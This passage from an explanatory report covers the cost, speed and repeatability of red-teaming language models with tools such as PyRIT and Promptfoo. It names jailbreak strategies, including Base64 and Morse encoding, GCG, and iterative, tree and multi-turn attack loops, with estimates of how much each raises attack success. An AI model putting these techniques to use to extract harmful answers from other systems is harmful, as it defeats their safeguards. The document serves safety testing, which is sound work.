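For example, one judge call costs (1,000 × $2 + 200 × $10) / 1,000,000, or $0.004, at Sol prices. The model-driven test makes just over twice as many calls but costs only 80 per cent more, because the extra calls are shorter on average.

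The two kinds of test cost nearly the same if the target is expensive and the other models are cheap. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 and $40 per million tokens, so 1,000 target calls would cost $20.80. With Luna as helper, checker and judge, the rule-based test would cost $21.00 and the model-driven one $21.37. However, Luna may not be good enough for those jobs and may refuse some of them.

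Older helper models can cost more than newer ones. PyRIT's paraphrase example uses GPT-4o, which OpenAI's *Pricing* listed in September 2026 at $2.50 and $10, 20 to 25 times the price of Luna.

Reasoning is the least predictable part of the bill. OpenAI says a higher reasoning setting doesn't change the price per token but can change the number of tokens used. If the helper wrote 3,000 tokens per call instead of 300, its share of the Sol bill would rise from $4.40 to $34.10. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, Willison (2026) asked the model to draw the same picture at different reasoning settings. The lowest setting took 7 seconds and cost 0.09 cents, and the highest took over five minutes and cost 3.4 cents. Rewording a sentence should need far less reasoning than drawing a picture, but users can't turn reasoning off in Haiku 5.5.

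Encoding prompts adds a smaller cost, because encoded text usually takes more tokens than the rule of thumb for ordinary English suggests, especially if it is a long string of binary digits. If the encoded prompts averaged 1,000 tokens instead of 100, 1,000 target calls at Sol prices would cost another $1.80.

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer half-price batch processing for work that can wait. Batching suits converters because no prompt depends on the target's reply. A rule-based test needs two batches in sequence, one for the target and one for the judge. A model-driven test needs at least four, because the tester has to collect and check the rewrites before sending them to the target.

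Human review can easily cost more than all the model calls. Comparing 1,000 rewrites with their seed prompts, at 30 seconds each, would take a person more than eight hours.

### Promptfoo's cost labels

Promptfoo labels each of its strategies by cost:

| Label | Strategies |
|---|---|
| Low | All 14 static entries, such as Base64 and Morse code, and one that repeats past failures |
| Medium | Five dynamic strategies, including academic framing and mathematical rewriting |
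| High | Five other dynamic strategies, including iterative and tree-based attacks, and all five multi-turn attacks |
| Variable | Custom strategies and stacks |

Promptfoo's cost labels don't include call counts or prices, so they are useful only for comparing strategies within the tool. They also don't match its estimates of how much each strategy increases attack success. GCG, which searches for effective prompts by calculation rather than by rewording, is labelled high-cost but has an estimated increase of 0–10 per cent. A medium-cost strategy that combines several published techniques has an estimate of 60–80 per cent, the same as the high-cost iterative attack.

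An attack loop also costs more against a safer target, because it runs for more turns. By default, some of Promptfoo's dynamic strategies stop when they obtain a harmful answer or use up their token budget. Suppose each turn of a ten-turn loop calls the attacker model, the target and the judge once each. The loop takes 3 calls if it succeeds on the first turn and 30 if it never succeeds, so 200 seed prompts could take from 600 to 6,000 calls.

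### Running time

Microsoft's *Converters with LLMs* page for PyRIT recommends a static method if one can do the task, because converters that call a model are "significantly slower". No simple rule can write a persuasive argument suited to each request, so that task needs a model.

Microsoft reports that one run of the tree example took 3.46 seconds. In that run, GPT-4o paraphrased the request, a rule added hyphens, and PyRIT printed the prompt without sending it to a target model or judge. The GPT-4o call probably took nearly all of the time, since adding hyphens to one sentence is almost instant.

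At that speed, 1,100 helper calls made one after another would take about 63 minutes. Running four at once, Promptfoo's default limit for generation requests, would cut this to about 16 minutes. A computer can encode 1,000 short prompts in Base64 in well under a second.

But one run is weak evidence for an average. Microsoft's French translation example took 5.93 seconds for three calls in sequence (translating the question, answering it and translating the answer), or about two seconds each. At that rate, the helper would need about 37 minutes. In a large test, supplier limits on how fast a customer can send requests may matter more than either figure.

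### Sending the same prompts again

Fixed rules without random choices give every target the same prompts. A helper model's wording can vary between runs, so one target may look safer only because it received weaker rewrites.

Setting the temperature to zero used to be a common way to reduce this variation, but some newer models don't allow it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*, the model returns an error if a request changes the temperature from its default. The tester can still keep the instruction and the model version constant, but not the sampling.

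The supplier can also change the helper. OpenAI has two model names for cybersecurity work that end in "latest". In September 2026 they pointed to GPT-5.6 models, and OpenAI plans to switch them to newer models as these come out and change the prices accordingly. A test that used one of those names could get a different helper at a different price, even if its own settings stayed the same.

Naming an exact version avoids this, but only while the supplier keeps that version running. Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 on 7 October 2026 and promises not to retire it before 7 October 2027. A tester may also want to upgrade sooner. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced GPT-6.2 Sol about eight weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol. Upgrading between tests of different targets makes the results hard to compare, as happened in Franco's persuasion tests.

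The same prompts, whether written by a language model or by fixed rules, can give different results when the test is repeated, because the target may sample its replies and the judge may change.

### Writing the rewrites once and storing them

Testers can avoid these differences by generating the rewrites once, checking them and storing the approved text for use on every target.

Storing also spreads the cost. For T targets, the number of calls is

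N(2 + r) + 2N × T

The first term covers the rewriting and the intent checks, which happen only once. With five targets, the example takes 12,100 calls and costs $53.40 at Sol prices. If the helper rewrote everything for each target, it would take 20,500 calls and cost $83.00. Fixed rules would take 10,000 calls and cost $46.00. Rewriting and checking once adds $7.40 for a single target, but only $1.48 per target for five.

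Using the same prompts also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose 200 stored prompts go to two targets. Target A complies with 40 of them (20 per cent) and target B with 28 (14 per cent). Both comply with 24 of the same prompts, which leaves 16 that succeed only on A and 4 that succeed only on B. If the tester treats the two sets of results as unrelated, the 95 per cent margin of error for the 6-point difference is

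1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80/200 + 0.14 × 0.86/200) ≈ 7.3 points

so the difference could be due to chance. Matching the results prompt by prompt removes much of the variation caused by some prompts being more effective than others:

1.96 × √(16 + 4 − (16 − 4)²/200) / 200 ≈ 4.3 points

The difference is now larger than the margin. If the helper had written new versions for each target, the tester could still match them by seed prompt, but the matching would probably be less effective because the wording would differ.

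Promptfoo has separate commands for generating tests and running them. It records when it created each set and how many tokens that took, and it doesn't count those tokens again when a tester reuses the set. A third command combines both steps and keeps the tests in line with the current settings, so changing a setting can replace the prompts. A software upgrade can also replace them, because Promptfoo changed how it recognises existing sets and regenerates those with the older type of fingerprint the next time a tester runs the generation step. A tester who needs the exact prompts should keep a separate copy.

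Saving prompts for reuse works less well for attack loops, which write each prompt in response to the target. A tester can save the messages sent to one target and send them to another, but the test then no longer adapts to the target's responses.

### When a stored set goes out of date

After developers train on a stored set of prompts or learn to block them, the attack success rate may fall only because the target recognises the old wording. Fixed rules have the same weakness. Promptfoo warns that its static strategies are easy to detect and that developers have often already patched their models against them.

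Public sets are the easiest for model developers to train on. Microsoft's *API Reference* lists PyRIT functions that download several of them, including a March 2025 version of SORRY-Bench. Developers can download the same files, which doesn't prove that any have trained on them, but a tester usually can't rule it out.

To look for the problem, testers can have the helper write two versions of each prompt at the start, check both, and keep the second set private and unused. If a later target complies with 5 per cent of the first set and 15 per cent of the reserved set, exposure is a likely explanation, provided that earlier targets would have complied with both sets at about the same rate. Comparing the first set with prompts written later is weaker evidence, because a newer helper may write better prompts. In the example, the reserved set adds $7.40 at Sol prices. It is no longer unused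 after its first test, and sending it to a hosted target gives the supplier a copy.

Promptfoo's Retry strategy builds a different kind of stored set by adding prompts that succeeded in earlier tests. It is a cheap way to check whether a known weakness has returned, but the results can exaggerate improvement. Suppose each of 1,000 prompts has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding each time it is sent. About 100 will succeed in the first test, and if the tester resends only those, about 10 will succeed again. It will look as if 90 per cent of the failures have been fixed, even though the target hasn't changed. Sending each saved prompt several times to both the old and new versions of the target would show whether the improvement is real.
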